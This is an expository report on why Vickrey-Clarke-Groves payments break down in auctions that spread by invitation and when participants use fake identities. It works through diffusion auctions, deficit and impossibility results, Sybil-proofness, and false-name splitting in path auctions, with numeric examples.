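# Why Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments fail when participants invite others or create fake identities

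## The VCG auction and the fixed list of bidders it assumes

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism allocates goods when each participant alone knows what the goods are worth to her. Participants report their values, the organiser chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays an amount equal to the loss her presence causes the others. The mechanism is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published the ideas behind it in 1961, 1971 and 1973 respectively. It is attractive because no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

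That promise holds for a fixed, known list of participants. Online, participants can often affect who is on the list. They can tell others about a sale or keep the news to themselves, and one person can register under several e-mail addresses. Both behaviors undo some of what VCG offers because of how it computes payments.

### One item at the second price

In a second-price auction, also known as a Vickrey auction, a seller has one item and every bidder submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

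The payment rule is easier to understand when compared with the obvious alternatives, as Nisan does in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. If the winner paid nothing, everyone would bid an enormous number. If she paid her own bid, she would bid below her value, since an honest bid would leave her with no gain. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe how this underbidding can give the item to someone who values it less. A bidder who values the item at $100 bids $70, thinking that will be enough, and loses to a more cautious bidder who values it at $90 and bids $80.

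Under the second-price rule, a bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. Suppose the item is worth v to her and the highest bid among the others is p. If v is above p, an honest bid wins and leaves her with a gain of v − p. Any other bid above p gives her the same gain, and a bid below p gives her nothing. If v is below p, an honest bid loses and she gains nothing. She could win only by bidding above p, and she would then pay more than the item is worth to her. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other bidders do. She can bid well without knowing what p will be.

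### The general rule

VCG extends the same idea to any number of goods. Write v<sub>j</sub>(x) for the value that participant j reports for an allocation x, and x* for the allocation with the highest total reported value. The organiser carries out x*, and participant i pays

$$p_i \;=\; \max_{x}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x^*).$$

The maximum is the most that everyone except i could have had in total if the organiser had chosen the allocation for them alone. The amount subtracted is the total they get under x*. The difference is the harm that i does to the others by taking part.

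For example, two identical items are for sale, and three bidders each want one, with values of 90, 50 and 30. The items go to the bidders with values of 90 and 50. Without the 90-bidder, the other two would get a total value of 50 + 30 = 80. With her, they get 50, so she pays the difference of 30. The 50-bidder also pays (90 + 30) − 90 = 30, and the losing bidder pays nothing. With a single item, the formula reduces to the second-price auction.

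Honest reporting is a dominant strategy. After paying, participant i's payoff is her true value for x*, plus the others' reported value for x*, minus the maximum in the formula. That maximum depends only on the others' reports, so she cannot change it and does best when the sum of the first two terms is as high as possible. An honest report makes the organiser choose the allocation that maximises this sum, so a false report can never leave her better off.

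This report judges auctions by four properties. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone, and *individually rational* if an honest participant never ends up worse off than by staying out. It is *efficient* if it allocates the goods to maximize *welfare*, the total value the winners place on what they receive, before any payments. It is *non-deficit* if the payments the seller receives always cover the rewards she pays out. Much of the literature calls this last property "weakly budget balanced".

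VCG has all four properties when the list of participants is fixed and nobody minds receiving the goods. Efficiency follows from the choice of x*, and the argument for incentive compatibility is two paragraphs above. Individual rationality holds because an honest participant's net gain is the best total value with her minus the best total without her, and adding a person with non-negative values cannot lower the best total. There is no deficit because each participant pays the difference between the most the others could have had without her and what they have with her, which is never negative. Nisan proves as a lemma that the organiser never pays any participant.

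### Where the fixed list enters the proof

The honesty argument assumes that participant i cannot influence the maximum in the payment formula. The organiser computes that maximum from other participants' reports, so the assumption holds only if the organiser knows who those participants are without relying on i, and only if each of them really is another person.

Auction theory has usually taken both for granted. Guo and Hao point out in *Emerging Methods of Auction Design in Social Networks* that classic models deal with a fixed group of bidders whom the seller can inform directly. Conitzer and Yokoo similarly distinguish the standard setting, where the organiser can observe true identities, from highly anonymous ones such as the internet, where the organiser often asks only for a valid e-mail address. If i decides whether j hears of the sale, she partly controls who counts among "the others".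 If i is also j, under a second address, she submits one of the "other" reports herself.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, formalize bidding under several identifiers. Each bidder privately holds a set of identifiers and cannot use anyone else's. The auctioneer sees the identifier on each bid but cannot tell which identifiers belong to the same bidder. A bidder may bid under some or all of her identifiers, and her gain is the total value of what she wins minus the total she pays across all of them. Honest behaviour now means bidding one's true value under one identifier and leaving the rest unused. Ordinary incentive compatibility does not guarantee that this is a dominant strategy, because it compares only the reports a bidder can make under a single identifier.

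### Auctions that spread by invitation

*Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model for auctions in which bidders invite other bidders. A seller with one item can reach only her own contacts. Each buyer who hears of the sale submits a pair (v′, r′), where v′ is her bid and r′ is the set of contacts she tells about the sale. Those contacts can then do the same. Auctions of this kind are called diffusion auctions.

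A buyer can leave people out of r′, but she cannot add real people she does not know. Anyone not reached by a chain of invitations makes no report. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks*. The seller invites A and B, B invites C and F, and C invites D. D also knows H but does not pass on the invitation, so the auction has five bidders when it could have had six. The basic model assumes that invitations are free and that everyone who hears of the sale can take part.

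The four properties carry over with some adjustment. Incentive compatible now means that bidding one's true value *and* inviting everyone one can is a dominant strategy. When a buyer withholds an invitation, some people may drop out of the sale, along with their reports. Li and colleagues account for this explicitly. In the definition of a dominant strategy, "whatever the others do" has to refer only to others who can still hear of the sale.

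Individual rationality requires less, only that a buyer who bids honestly never makes a loss. Li and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, require this however few people she invites. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (a Sybil is a fake identity), require it only when she also invites all her contacts, and they note that the two versions are equivalent in their setting.

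These definitions measure efficiency only among the people who report. A second-price auction in which nobody invites anyone is efficient by that standard, even if one of the bidders knows the person who values the item most and didn't invite her. An organiser who wants the item to reach her needs both efficiency and incentive compatibility.

### The example network

The numbers in the following network stay the same from one mechanism to the next. It follows an example that Chen and colleagues use.

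| Buyer | Value for the item | Who can tell her of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | the seller |
| d | 30 | the seller |
| b | 50 | a |
| c | 90 | a |

The seller's simplest option is to hold a second-price auction among only her own contacts. Then d wins and pays 20, so welfare is 30 and revenue is 20. The buyers with values 50 and 90 never take part. If the seller had known all four buyers from the start, c would have won and paid 50, raising revenue by 30 and welfare by 60. In a larger network that Guo and Hao work through, a contacts-only auction likewise sells the item for 2 to a buyer who values it at 3, while a buyer further out values it at 12.

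The contacts-only auction is incentive compatible, but only trivially. People invited by the contacts cannot win or affect the price, so a buyer neither gains nor loses by inviting them. The auction is still a useful baseline because an organiser can always run it, and a more complicated mechanism should offer her some advantage over it.

Opening the second-price auction to invited buyers would not bring in b and c, because a has no reason to invite them. With her value of 20, she loses to d whether or not she tells them about the auction, so she gains nothing by telling them. If her value were 40 and she stayed silent, she would beat d, pay 30, and be 10 better off. If she invited c, c would win with a bid of 90 and a would get nothing. Even with a value of 100, she would not invite c, because she would win either way but would pay 90 instead of 30 if c took part.

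The same holds on any network. In a second-price auction, a bidder gains her value minus the highest rival bid if she wins, and nothing if she loses. A newcomer can raise the highest rival bid but cannot lower it. Inviting people therefore never increases a bidder's gain and sometimes reduces it, so a second-price auction open to invited buyers is not incentive compatible in the wider sense. Li and colleagues see this as a general conflict between a seller who wants many bidders and bidders who do not. Nine years later, *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes getting buyers to invite one another as a central challenge in designing these auctions.

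### Critical buyers

If buyers gain by not inviting others, the seller has to reward invitations, and she needs a way to tell whose invitations mattered. Most mechanisms for this rely on identifying which buyers are *critical* to others. Buyer A is critical to buyer B if every chain of invitations from the seller to B passes through A. Li and colleagues call such buyers diffusion critical nodes, Guo and colleagues call the relation invitational domination, and Chen and colleagues borrow the term "dominator" from graph theory.

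A buyer is critical to another if removing her from the network leaves the seller unable to reach the other. Removing a cuts off both b and c, so a is critical to both. Removing d cuts off nobody else, and neither does removing b or c, since they invite no one.

A buyer who invites someone is critical to that person only if they would not otherwise hear of the sale. Suppose that d also knew c. If both a and d invited c, c would hear of the sale even without a, so a would be critical only to b. If d did not invite c, the organiser would see only the route through a, and a would be critical to c as well. Whether a buyer is critical therefore depends on the invitations that buyers actually send, and one buyer can make another critical by not inviting someone.

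Li and colleagues define a buyer's critical sequence as her critical buyers, in the order in which the news must reach them, followed by the buyer herself. The news can reach c only through a, so c's sequence is a, c. The seller tells d directly, so d's sequence is just d. If c were the only person who knew another buyer, e, then e's sequence would be a, c, e. Every participating buyer has exactly one critical sequence, even when many different chains of invitations lead to her, because it includes only the buyers who appear in every chain.

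Guo and Hao note that critical buyers are scarce in large, well-connected networks, since most buyers can hear of a sale by more than one route. A mechanism that rewards only critical buyers may therefore give most participants little reason to pass the news on. In the example network, though, the two buyers with the highest values can hear of the sale only through a. Without her, the highest value is d's 30, but it rises to c's 90 if she takes part and invites both her contacts. The VCG formula charges people for the harm they do to others, so a's charge is negative and the seller owes her money.

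## Paying for invitations with VCG, and the deficit that follows

A buyer's VCG payment depends on what the auction would look like without her. On a network, some buyers hear of the sale only through her, so the organiser has to decide whether to remove them too. Li and colleagues remove them. A buyer's *branch* is the buyer herself and everyone to whom she is critical. In the example network, a's branch is a, b and c, and each of the other three buyers is alone in hers.

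### What each buyer pays

The organiser again carries out x*, the allocation with the highest total reported value among everyone who takes part. Write W for that total, W<sub>−i</sub> for the highest total that the buyers outside i's branch could reach on their own, and v<sub>i</sub>(x*) for i's reported value for x*. Buyer i pays

$$p_i \;=\; W_{-i}\;-\;\bigl(W - v_i(x^*)\bigr).$$

This formula differs from the ordinary one only in its first term, which leaves out i's whole branch instead of i alone. With a fixed list of participants, both terms cover the same people and nobody's payment is negative. Here the second term includes people the first leaves out, so if one of them wins, i's payment can fall below zero, and the seller owes her the difference.

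For a single item, let H be the highest bid and h<sub>i</sub> the highest bid from outside buyer i's branch, or zero if there are no buyers outside it. The winner pays h<sub>i</sub>, and every other buyer pays h<sub>i</sub> − H. This second payment is zero if the highest bidder is outside the buyer's branch, because removing the branch doesn't change the highest bid. It is negative if she is critical to the winner and everyone outside her branch bid less than H.

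On the example network, with everyone honest, c wins with her bid of 90:

| Buyer | Branch | Highest bid outside the branch | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, c | 30 | 30 − 90 = −60 | 60 |
| d | d | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| c | c | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The seller collects 50 from c and pays 60 to a, so she loses 10. Compared with a second-price auction among her own contacts, VCG raises welfare from 30 to 90 but leaves her 30 worse off.

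The item is worth 90 to c, but a and c together gain 100, and the seller pays the difference of 10. Without a, the highest value would be 30, so a gains 60. Without c, it would be 50, so c gains 40. The increase from 50 to 90 requires both of them, since a has to pass on the news and c has to bid, but VCG credits each of them with the full 40.

### Why inviting everyone is a dominant strategy

The deficit occurs even when every buyer reports truthfully and withholds no invitations. As with a fixed list, buyer i's payoff is her true value for x*, plus the others' reported value for x*, minus a third term, which is now W<sub>−i</sub>.

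Bidder i cannot affect the last term. The buyers outside her branch hear of the sale through some chain that avoids her, so they take part whether or not she invites anyone, and she cannot change their reports. The organiser no longer counts anyone whose presence depends on her when working out what the others could have had without her. This repairs the step in the honesty proof that fails when one bidder controls whether another hears of the sale.

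The other two terms add up to the total value of x*, measured by i's true value and everyone else's reports. Suppose i submits a false bid and sends only some of her invitations, and the organiser chooses allocation x. If she had invited everyone, x would still have been possible, because extra invitations only add participants. If she had also bid honestly, the organiser would have chosen the allocation with the highest total by this measure, so the total would have been at least as high as under x. She therefore can't gain by bidding falsely, withholding invitations, or doing both. Li and colleagues prove this in two steps, first for bids and then for invitations.

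Individual rationality also follows. An honest buyer i gains W − W<sub>−i</sub>, which is never negative because the organiser can always choose the allocation that would be best without i's branch.

VCG gives different results in two cases from the second-price auction. If a's value were 40, she would still gain 10 by not inviting c, but if she invited c, she would lose the item and receive 90 − 30 = 60. If her value were 100, she would win and pay 30 whether or not she invited c, because c is in her branch and so c's bid does not count towards her price.

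VCG on a network is thus incentive compatible, individually rational and efficient, and its only failure is the deficit. Lee (2017), in *Mechanisms with Referrals*, found the same properties and the same failure in a version of VCG that rewards referrals, and attributed the deficit to paying too much for them.

### The seller's revenue

To compute the revenue from a single item, an organiser needs only the winner's critical sequence. Number the buyers in it from 1, the first to hear the news, to k, the winner. Everyone else pays zero. The winner pays h<sub>k</sub>, and each earlier buyer i receives H − h<sub>i</sub>, so the seller's revenue is

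$$h_k-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(H-h_i)\;=\;h_1+h_2+\dots+h_k-(k-1)H.$$

In the example network, the sequence is a, c, and the revenue is 30 + 50 − 90 = −10. If the winner has no critical buyers, k is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary second price.

Li and colleagues arrange the terms differently. They start from h<sub>1</sub>, the highest bid the seller could get without the first buyer in the sequence, and subtract H − h<sub>i</sub> for every later buyer, including the winner. VCG therefore never earns more than h<sub>1</sub>, which is what their replacement, the information diffusion mechanism, earns.

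The seller breaks even when the average of the h<sub>i</sub> equals (k − 1)/k of the highest bid, H. This fraction is one-half with one critical buyer before the winner, two-thirds with two, and nine-tenths with nine. The more buyers the news has to pass through, the closer the outside bids must be, on average, to the winning bid.

Li and colleagues use an extreme case to prove that VCG can run a deficit. The seller and l buyers form a line, with the seller at one end. The buyer at the other end values the item at 1, and everyone else values it at 0. This last buyer wins and pays nothing, because all the other bids are zero. Each of the l − 1 buyers between the seller and the winner is critical to the winner and receives 1, so the seller loses l − 1. With 101 buyers, the seller gives away the item and pays out 100. If she had sold it to her only contact at the second price, she would have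 broken even.

No single-item network with the same number of buyers and the same top value can have a larger deficit. None of the h<sub>i</sub> can be negative, so the deficit is at most (k − 1)H, and k cannot exceed the number of buyers. Takanashi, Kawasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency in Truthful Auctions via a Social Network*, measure other mechanisms' deficits against this worst case. *Customer Sharing in Economic Networks with Costs* (2018), which studies a related model where passing an item along a network has a cost, notes that VCG's deficit can grow in proportion to the number of participants.

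### Which networks cause large deficits

Deficits are large when the winner's critical sequence is long and her bid is far above the bids that would remain without the buyers in it. The total number of buyers matters much less. For example, a seller whose thousand buyers are all direct contacts gets the ordinary second price.

Suppose a can reach c only through another buyer, m, who values the item at 0. The highest bid outside m's branch is b's 50, so m receives 90 − 50 = 40. Nobody else's payment changes, so the seller's loss grows from 10 to 50. A second such intermediary would raise the loss to 90. Like a, each intermediary only passes on one message, but receives a full reward because they could have stopped c from taking part.

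Competition from outside the branch helps the seller. If d's value in the original network were 40 instead of 30, a would receive 50, c would pay 50, and the seller would break even. If it were 60, c would pay 60 and a would receive 30, so the seller would earn 30, more than the 20 she would get from her contacts alone. VCG on a network can therefore be profitable, but the seller cannot be sure of a profit before she sees the bids.

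The seller does even better when there is a second route to the winner. Suppose d also knows c, and both a and d invite her. Neither is then critical to c, so nobody gets a reward. Buyer c still pays 50, and the seller earns 50 instead of losing 10. The invitation from d is worth 60 to the seller, but d neither gains nor loses by sending it. Inviting c is still a dominant strategy for d, but only because she is indifferent. Buyer a would gain 60 if d did not invite c, and could afford to pay d not to. Incentive compatibility ensures that no buyer gains by deviating alone, but it does not prevent deals like this.

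Such second routes are common in well-connected networks, so VCG should rarely run a large deficit there. Large deficits are more likely when a seller has few contacts and her best customers are several introductions away, which is also when she most needs invitations.

Running VCG but cancelling the sale whenever revenue is negative would prevent a deficit, but on the example network it would lead a to leave out c. If she invites both b and c, the organiser cancels the sale and she gets nothing. If she invites only b, then b wins and pays 30, a receives 20, and the seller keeps 10. The item therefore goes to b, who values it at 50, instead of c, who values it at 90.

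Capping a's reward at the winner's payment does not work either. With honest bids, c pays 50 and a's reward falls from 60 to 50. But if a bids 60 instead of 20, c pays 60 and a's reward rises back to 60. The cap makes her reward depend on her own bid, so she gains by bidding above her true value.

### No payment rule avoids the deficit

Takanashi and colleagues proved, using a case with only two buyers, that no diffusion auction can be incentive compatible, individually rational, efficient and non-deficit at the same time.

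The seller knows only buyer a, and only a knows buyer b. Buyer a values the item at x and b values it at y, with x < y. In any auction that is efficient, incentive compatible and individually rational, b wins if both buyers are honest. The argument below follows the one that *Characterizations of Network Auctions and Generalizations of VCG* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives for networks in general.

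*The seller can charge b at most x.* Suppose the seller charged x + ε, for some ε > 0. Then b could bid x + ε/2, which is still the highest bid, so by efficiency b would still win. Individual rationality would limit b's payment to x + ε/2, because the organiser cannot tell b from a buyer whose true value is x + ε/2. The false bid would save b money, so the auction would not be incentive compatible.

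*The seller must pay a at least y.* Suppose a received only y − ε. If a's true value were y − ε/2, she could invite nobody and win as the only bidder. By the same argument as for b, she would pay at most the highest bid left without her, which is zero. This would gain her at least y − ε/2. To make inviting b at least as good, the auction must therefore pay a at least y − ε/2 when she bids y − ε/2, invites b and loses to b.

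The real a values the item at x, but she can also bid y − ε/2 and invite b. The organiser sees the same reports and pays her the same amount, which is more than the y − ε she would get by being honest. Only a reward of at least y removes her incentive to lie.

The seller thus receives at most x from b and pays a at least y, so she loses at least y − x. If the example network contained only a and c, with values of 20 and 90, she would lose at least 70. Under VCG she would lose exactly 70, because c would pay 20 and a would receive 90.

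The reward has to be so large because a's value is private. Keeping quiet would be worth only 20 to her, but the seller does not know that. A reward that grew with her bid would tempt her to overbid, so the seller has to pay her the same amount whether her value is 20 or just below 90. Takanashi and colleagues compare their theorem to a 1983 result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite on trade between one buyer and one seller, where private values also prevent an efficient mechanism from paying for itself.

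Xiao and colleagues extend the two bounds to every single-item network. In any efficient, incentive compatible and individually rational auction, the winner pays at most the highest bid from outside her branch, and every other buyer i gains at least H − h<sub>i</sub>. VCG meets both bounds exactly, so no auction with these three properties earns the seller more. On the example network, every such auction loses the seller at least 10.

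Later papers credit the theorem to different groups. *Multi-Unit Auction over a Social Network*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, cites Takanashi and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues credit Li and co-authors. Takanashi and colleagues proved the theorem in April 2019. Li, Hao and Zhao (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions*, reached the same conclusion differently, by describing all the auctions in which bidding honestly and inviting all of one's contacts is a dominant strategy.

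### Conditions for incentive compatibility

In an ordinary single-item auction where losers pay nothing, incentive compatibility means that the rule for choosing the winner also determines the price. Raising a bid must never turn a winner into a loser, and the winner must pay her *critical bid*, the lowest bid with which she would still have won (Myerson's lemma).

Diffusion auctions complicate it in two ways. A buyer's critical bid can depend on whom she invites, and losers may receive money. Li, Hao and Zhao therefore treat each buyer as facing two possible payments, one if she wins and one if she loses. Fix the other buyers' reports, and let r be the set of people she invites. Write t(r) for her critical bid, and p<sup>win</sup>(r) and p<sup>lose</sup>(r) for the two payments. A single-item diffusion auction is incentive compatible if and only if it meets four conditions for every buyer:

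1. The allocation is value-monotone: with her invitations fixed, a winner who raises her bid still wins.
2. Neither payment depends on her own bid, except that the bid determines which of the two applies.
3. The difference between the payments is her critical bid: p<sup>win</sup>(r) − p<sup>lose</sup>(r) = t(r).
4. Neither payment goes up when she invites more people.

The third condition is necessary because if the difference were larger than t(r), a buyer whose value was only just high enough to win would prefer to lose. If the difference were smaller, a buyer whose value was just below t(r) would prefer to bid more and win. The fourth condition is necessary because a buyer whose payment rose with her invitations would leave some of them out.

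The conditions are also sufficient. By condition 4, a buyer cannot lower either payment by leaving people out, so a false report could help her only by changing whether she wins. An honest winner has a value v of at least t(r). If she deliberately lost, her payoff would be at most −p<sup>lose</sup>(r), which equals t(r) − p<sup>win</sup>(r) by condition 3. This is no more than her honest payoff, v − p<sup>win</sup>(r). An honest loser has a value of at most t(r), so by the same comparison she cannot gain by winning.

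Individual rationality adds one more requirement: a buyer who invites nobody and loses must not have to pay.

Buyer a's position in the example network shows how VCG meets the conditions and why a second-price auction open to invited buyers does not:

| Whom a invites | a's critical bid | VCG, if a wins | VCG, if a loses | Second price, if a wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 30 | pays 30 | pays 0 | pays 30 |
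| b | 50 | pays 30 | receives 20 | pays 50 |
| b and c | 90 | pays 30 | receives 60 | pays 90 |

Under the second-price rule, a's price for winning rises from 30 to 90 as she invites more people, which breaks the fourth condition. Under VCG, her price stays at 30, so the third condition requires her reward for losing to grow by as much as her critical bid does.

The same reasoning limits what any efficient auction can charge. By condition 4, a winner pays no more after inviting people than she would have paid after inviting nobody, so p<sup>win</sup>(r) ≤ p<sup>win</sup>(∅). By condition 3 and the requirement for individual rationality, p<sup>win</sup>(∅) ≤ t(∅). Subtracting t(r) gives the limit for losers:

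$$p^{\text{win}}(r)\le t(\varnothing),\qquad p^{\text{lose}}(r)\le t(\varnothing)-t(r).$$

In an efficient auction, t(∅) is the highest bid from outside the buyer's branch, and t(r) for a loser is the highest bid overall. The two limits therefore equal the VCG payments. Li, Hao and Zhao conclude that VCG has the highest revenue of any efficient auction that is incentive compatible and individually rational. Since VCG sometimes runs a deficit, every such auction sometimes runs a deficit too.

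Their result gives the revenue-maximising payments for any allocation rule, efficient or not, under which a buyer who wins would still win if she bid more or invited fewer people. Guo and colleagues describe a second family of allocation rules, under which inviting more people makes it easier to win. Buyers then have a reason to invite others without being paid for it, and the revenue-maximising payments give losers nothing, so the seller never runs a deficit. But on some networks no rule of this kind is efficient.

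### Giving up part of a property

Xiao and colleagues try to avoid the deficit by slightly relaxing one of the four properties, incentive compatibility. Their participation VCG mechanism is efficient, individually rational and non-deficit, but it guarantees only that a buyer cannot gain by bidding below her value or withholding invitations. A loser's reward is the amount by which she would raise the highest bid if she took part without inviting anyone. If a bids her true value of 20, her reward is zero because d bids 30, and the seller keeps all 50 of c's payment. But a can bid 80 instead. She still loses to c, but she would now raise the highest bid from 30 to 80 on her own, so she receives 50. The only deterrent is the risk of outbidding c and having to buy the item.

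Takanashi and colleagues keep incentive compatibility but give up some efficiency to get a smaller worst-case deficit. The organiser picks a fraction α between 0 and 1 and orders the buyers by distance from the seller, breaking ties in a fixed order. The item goes to the first buyer in this order who bids at least αH. Welfare is then always at least α times the maximum, and the largest possible deficit is α times that of VCG.

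That guarantee limits only the worst-case loss, and the seller can still lose more than she would under VCG. On the example network, suppose α is one half and the line is a, d, b, c. The threshold is 45, so b wins with her bid of 50 and pays 30. Each person ahead of b receives αH minus the highest bid ahead of their own place in line, whether or not they are critical to anyone, so a receives 45 and d receives 25. The seller loses 40 and welfare is 50, whereas under VCG the seller would lose 10 and welfare would be 90.

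An organiser who cares more about welfare than revenue, such as a public body with a budget, could accept the deficit and use VCG unchanged. To work out her largest possible loss, she needs upper limits on the item's value and the length of the critical sequence. The value may be easy to estimate, but she can safely estimate the length only if each name in the sequence belongs to a different person, because VCG pays a separate reward for each name.

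## Testing VCG for fake identities on a network

Suppose buyer a opens a second account, a<sub>1</sub>. She invites a<sub>1</sub> from her first account and then invites b and c from a<sub>1</sub>. Every chain of invitations to c now passes through both accounts. If either account were missing, the highest remaining bid would be d's 30, so VCG pays each account 60, as Chen and colleagues show. Buyer c still pays 50, and the seller's loss grows from 10 to 70.

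Each extra name adds another 60 to a's reward. With k fake names in a row, the seller's revenue is 50 − 60(k + 1):

| Fake names | a's total reward | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −10 |
| 1 | 120 | −70 |
| 2 | 180 | −130 |
| 10 | 660 | −610 |

The item still goes to c, and b and c would have heard of the sale anyway, but VCG credits a with the same gain several times.

### When the extra names pay

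Every name earns the full 60 only if two conditions hold. The first is that every name except the last bids 30 or less. When the organiser works out the result without a<sub>1</sub>, a's first name is still in the auction. If that name had bid 40, the highest remaining bid would be 40, and a<sub>1</sub> would earn only 50. The last name's bid doesn't affect the rewards as long as it is below c's.

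Xiao and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails. The seller knows only a buyer with a value of 10, who knows another buyer with a value of 100. The first buyer receives 100 if she is honest. If she adds a fake identity between herself and the second buyer, she receives 100 under her own name and 90 under the fake one, because her own bid of 10 reduces the second payment by 10. If she also bids zero under her own name, she receives 200 in total.

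The second condition is that c can hear of the sale only through the whole chain. If a also invited c from her first account, a<sub>1</sub> would not be critical to c and would earn nothing. Fake names placed side by side fail for the same reason, since c could hear from either. As with a single name, a would earn nothing if d also invited c. But nobody else can create a route around a by inviting a<sub>1</sub>, because only a knows that account.

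An organiser can test whether VCG is vulnerable to fake identities by checking whether it pays a losing buyer a reward. If it does, the buyer can collect the reward again by adding a fake identity behind her real one in the network and bidding low under her own name.

### The formal definition

In the attack Chen and colleagues define, buyer i has value v<sub>i</sub> and contacts r<sub>i</sub>, and she enters under her own name and k fake ones. Let φ be the set of all k + 1 names. Under each name, she can submit any bid and invite anyone in r<sub>i</sub> or φ. Nobody outside φ can invite a fake name.

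Write p<sub>j</sub> for the payment of name j, and let w be 1 if one of the names wins and 0 otherwise. If u<sub>i</sub> is what she gains by entering once, bidding v<sub>i</sub> and inviting all her contacts, then the mechanism is *Sybil-proof* when

$$u_i\;\ge\; v_i\,w-\sum_{j\in\varphi}p_j$$

for every buyer, every number of fake names and every combination of reports, whatever the others do. The case k = 0 covers false bids and withheld invitations under a single name, so every Sybil-proof mechanism is also incentive compatible. The definition doesn't cover real accomplices. A mechanism can be Sybil-proof and still lose money to two friends who coordinate their bids.

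### Fake winners

The definition also allows a fake identity to bid more than the item is worth to the buyer who created it. Under VCG, such a bid hurts the seller more than a chain of low bids does, and even a buyer who knows no other buyers can make one.

Suppose d opens a second account, d<sub>1</sub>, invites it, and bids 1,000 under that name. d<sub>1</sub> wins and pays c's bid of 90. Since d is critical to d<sub>1</sub>, she receives 1,000 − 90 = 910 under her own name. She ends up with 820 and an item worth 30 to her. A higher bid would have earned her more, so the seller's possible loss has no limit. Adding a second route to c doesn't prevent this, because d supplies the winner herself.

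In their model, Zhang and colleagues assume a maximum bid, which limits what each name can earn. But if the maximum were 100, d could still place seven names, including her own, in front of a fake winner. Each of the seven would receive 10 and the winner would pay 90, so she would pay 20 overall for an item worth 30 to her, a gain of 10.

### Why a bigger budget does not help

An organiser cannot protect an efficient auction from fake names even by accepting a deficit. Xiao and colleagues' lower bound on rewards implies that every efficient, incentive compatible and individually rational auction pays at least 60 to each of a's names, since the organiser cannot tell them from separate buyers. To make honesty as attractive as using k fake names, such an auction would have to pay an honest a at least 60(k + 1) for every k, which no finite payment can satisfy. A Sybil-proof and individually rational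 auction on a network must therefore sometimes sell to someone other than the highest bidder, however much the seller is willing to lose.

The participation VCG mechanism gives up part of incentive compatibility, but the seller never runs a deficit, even when a buyer uses a fake identity. In the example with values of 10 and 100, the first buyer receives 10 if she is honest and gains another 10 by adding a fake identity that bids 20.

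### Buying a route instead of selling an item

Organisers also use VCG to buy things that several people must supply together. In a path auction, the organiser wants a route between two points in a network, and each link has an owner who privately knows her cost of providing it. The links might be cables, roads, or introductions that lead a job seeker to an employer. VCG chooses the route with the lowest total bid. It pays each owner on that route the highest amount she could have bid without losing, which is the total bid of the cheapest route without her minus the other owners' bids on the chosen route.

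Suppose that the cheapest route is a single link that costs its owner 10, and the alternative costs 30. An honest owner receives 30. If she presents her link as two links with different owners and bids 5 for each, each name receives 30 − 5 = 25, for a total of 50. She can do even better by bidding zero for each piece:

| Names | Total payment if the bids add up to 10 | Total payment if every bid is zero |
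|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 |
| k | 20k + 10 | 30k |

Splitting can also make the organiser choose a route that costs more to provide. If the alternative cost only 8, the owner would lose with an honest bid of 10. With two names that each bid zero, she would win and receive 16, which is more than her own cost and twice the cost of the alternative.

*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) calls this *self-division*. It works only if the organiser doesn't already know which links exist. The paper distinguishes it from *identifier splitting*, in which someone who really owns several links bids for them under different names. In an example of identifier splitting from *False-Name-Proof Mechanisms for Path Auctions in Social Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues), one person owns all three links of a route, each link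 costs 1, and the alternative route costs 10. VCG pays her 10 if she bids under one name and 24 if she bids under three.

### How much protection costs

Routes with many links can be expensive even when nobody cheats. Suppose there are two separate routes of n links each, one with a total cost of 10 and the other 30. *Frugality in Path Auctions*, by Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, shows that for any incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism, some division of these costs among the links forces the organiser to pay at least 10 + 10n. VCG pays 10 + 20n. An owner who splits her link makes the organiser pay as if n were larger.

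The organiser can discourage splitting by favouring routes with fewer names. Iwasaki and colleagues' first mechanism multiplies a route's total bid by 2<sup>k−1</sup>, where k is the number of names on it, and buys the route with the lowest result. It pays each winner the most she could have bid and still won.

In the example, suppose the alternative is also a single link. The honest owner again receives 30. If she splits her link in two and bids 5 for each piece, her route counts as 20 and still wins, but each name receives only 10. If she bids zero for both pieces, each name receives 15, for a total of 30. With three names that bid zero, she receives 22.50 in total. Every extra name halves the amount each name can receive, which at least cancels the benefit of adding it.

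The penalty also applies to real teams. If three different people owned three links with a total cost of 10, their route would count as costing 40, and the organiser would buy the alternative for 30.

Iwasaki and colleagues use the *frugality ratio* to measure such losses in general. It divides the mechanism's total payments by a benchmark, and takes the largest result over all possible costs. The benchmark is what the organiser would pay in the cheapest equilibrium of a first-price auction, where winners receive their own bids. In the one-link example, it is 30, because the owner can ask for up to 30 before the organiser switches to the alternative. The benchmark can therefore be much higher than the true cost of the route.

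The first mechanism's ratio is at most 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is now the number of links in the whole network, including links the organiser doesn't buy. With ten links, the mechanism could pay up to 1,024 times the benchmark. Iwasaki and colleagues also prove that the worst-case ratio of any mechanism that prevents self-division must grow exponentially, and is at least some constant times 2<sup>n</sup>.

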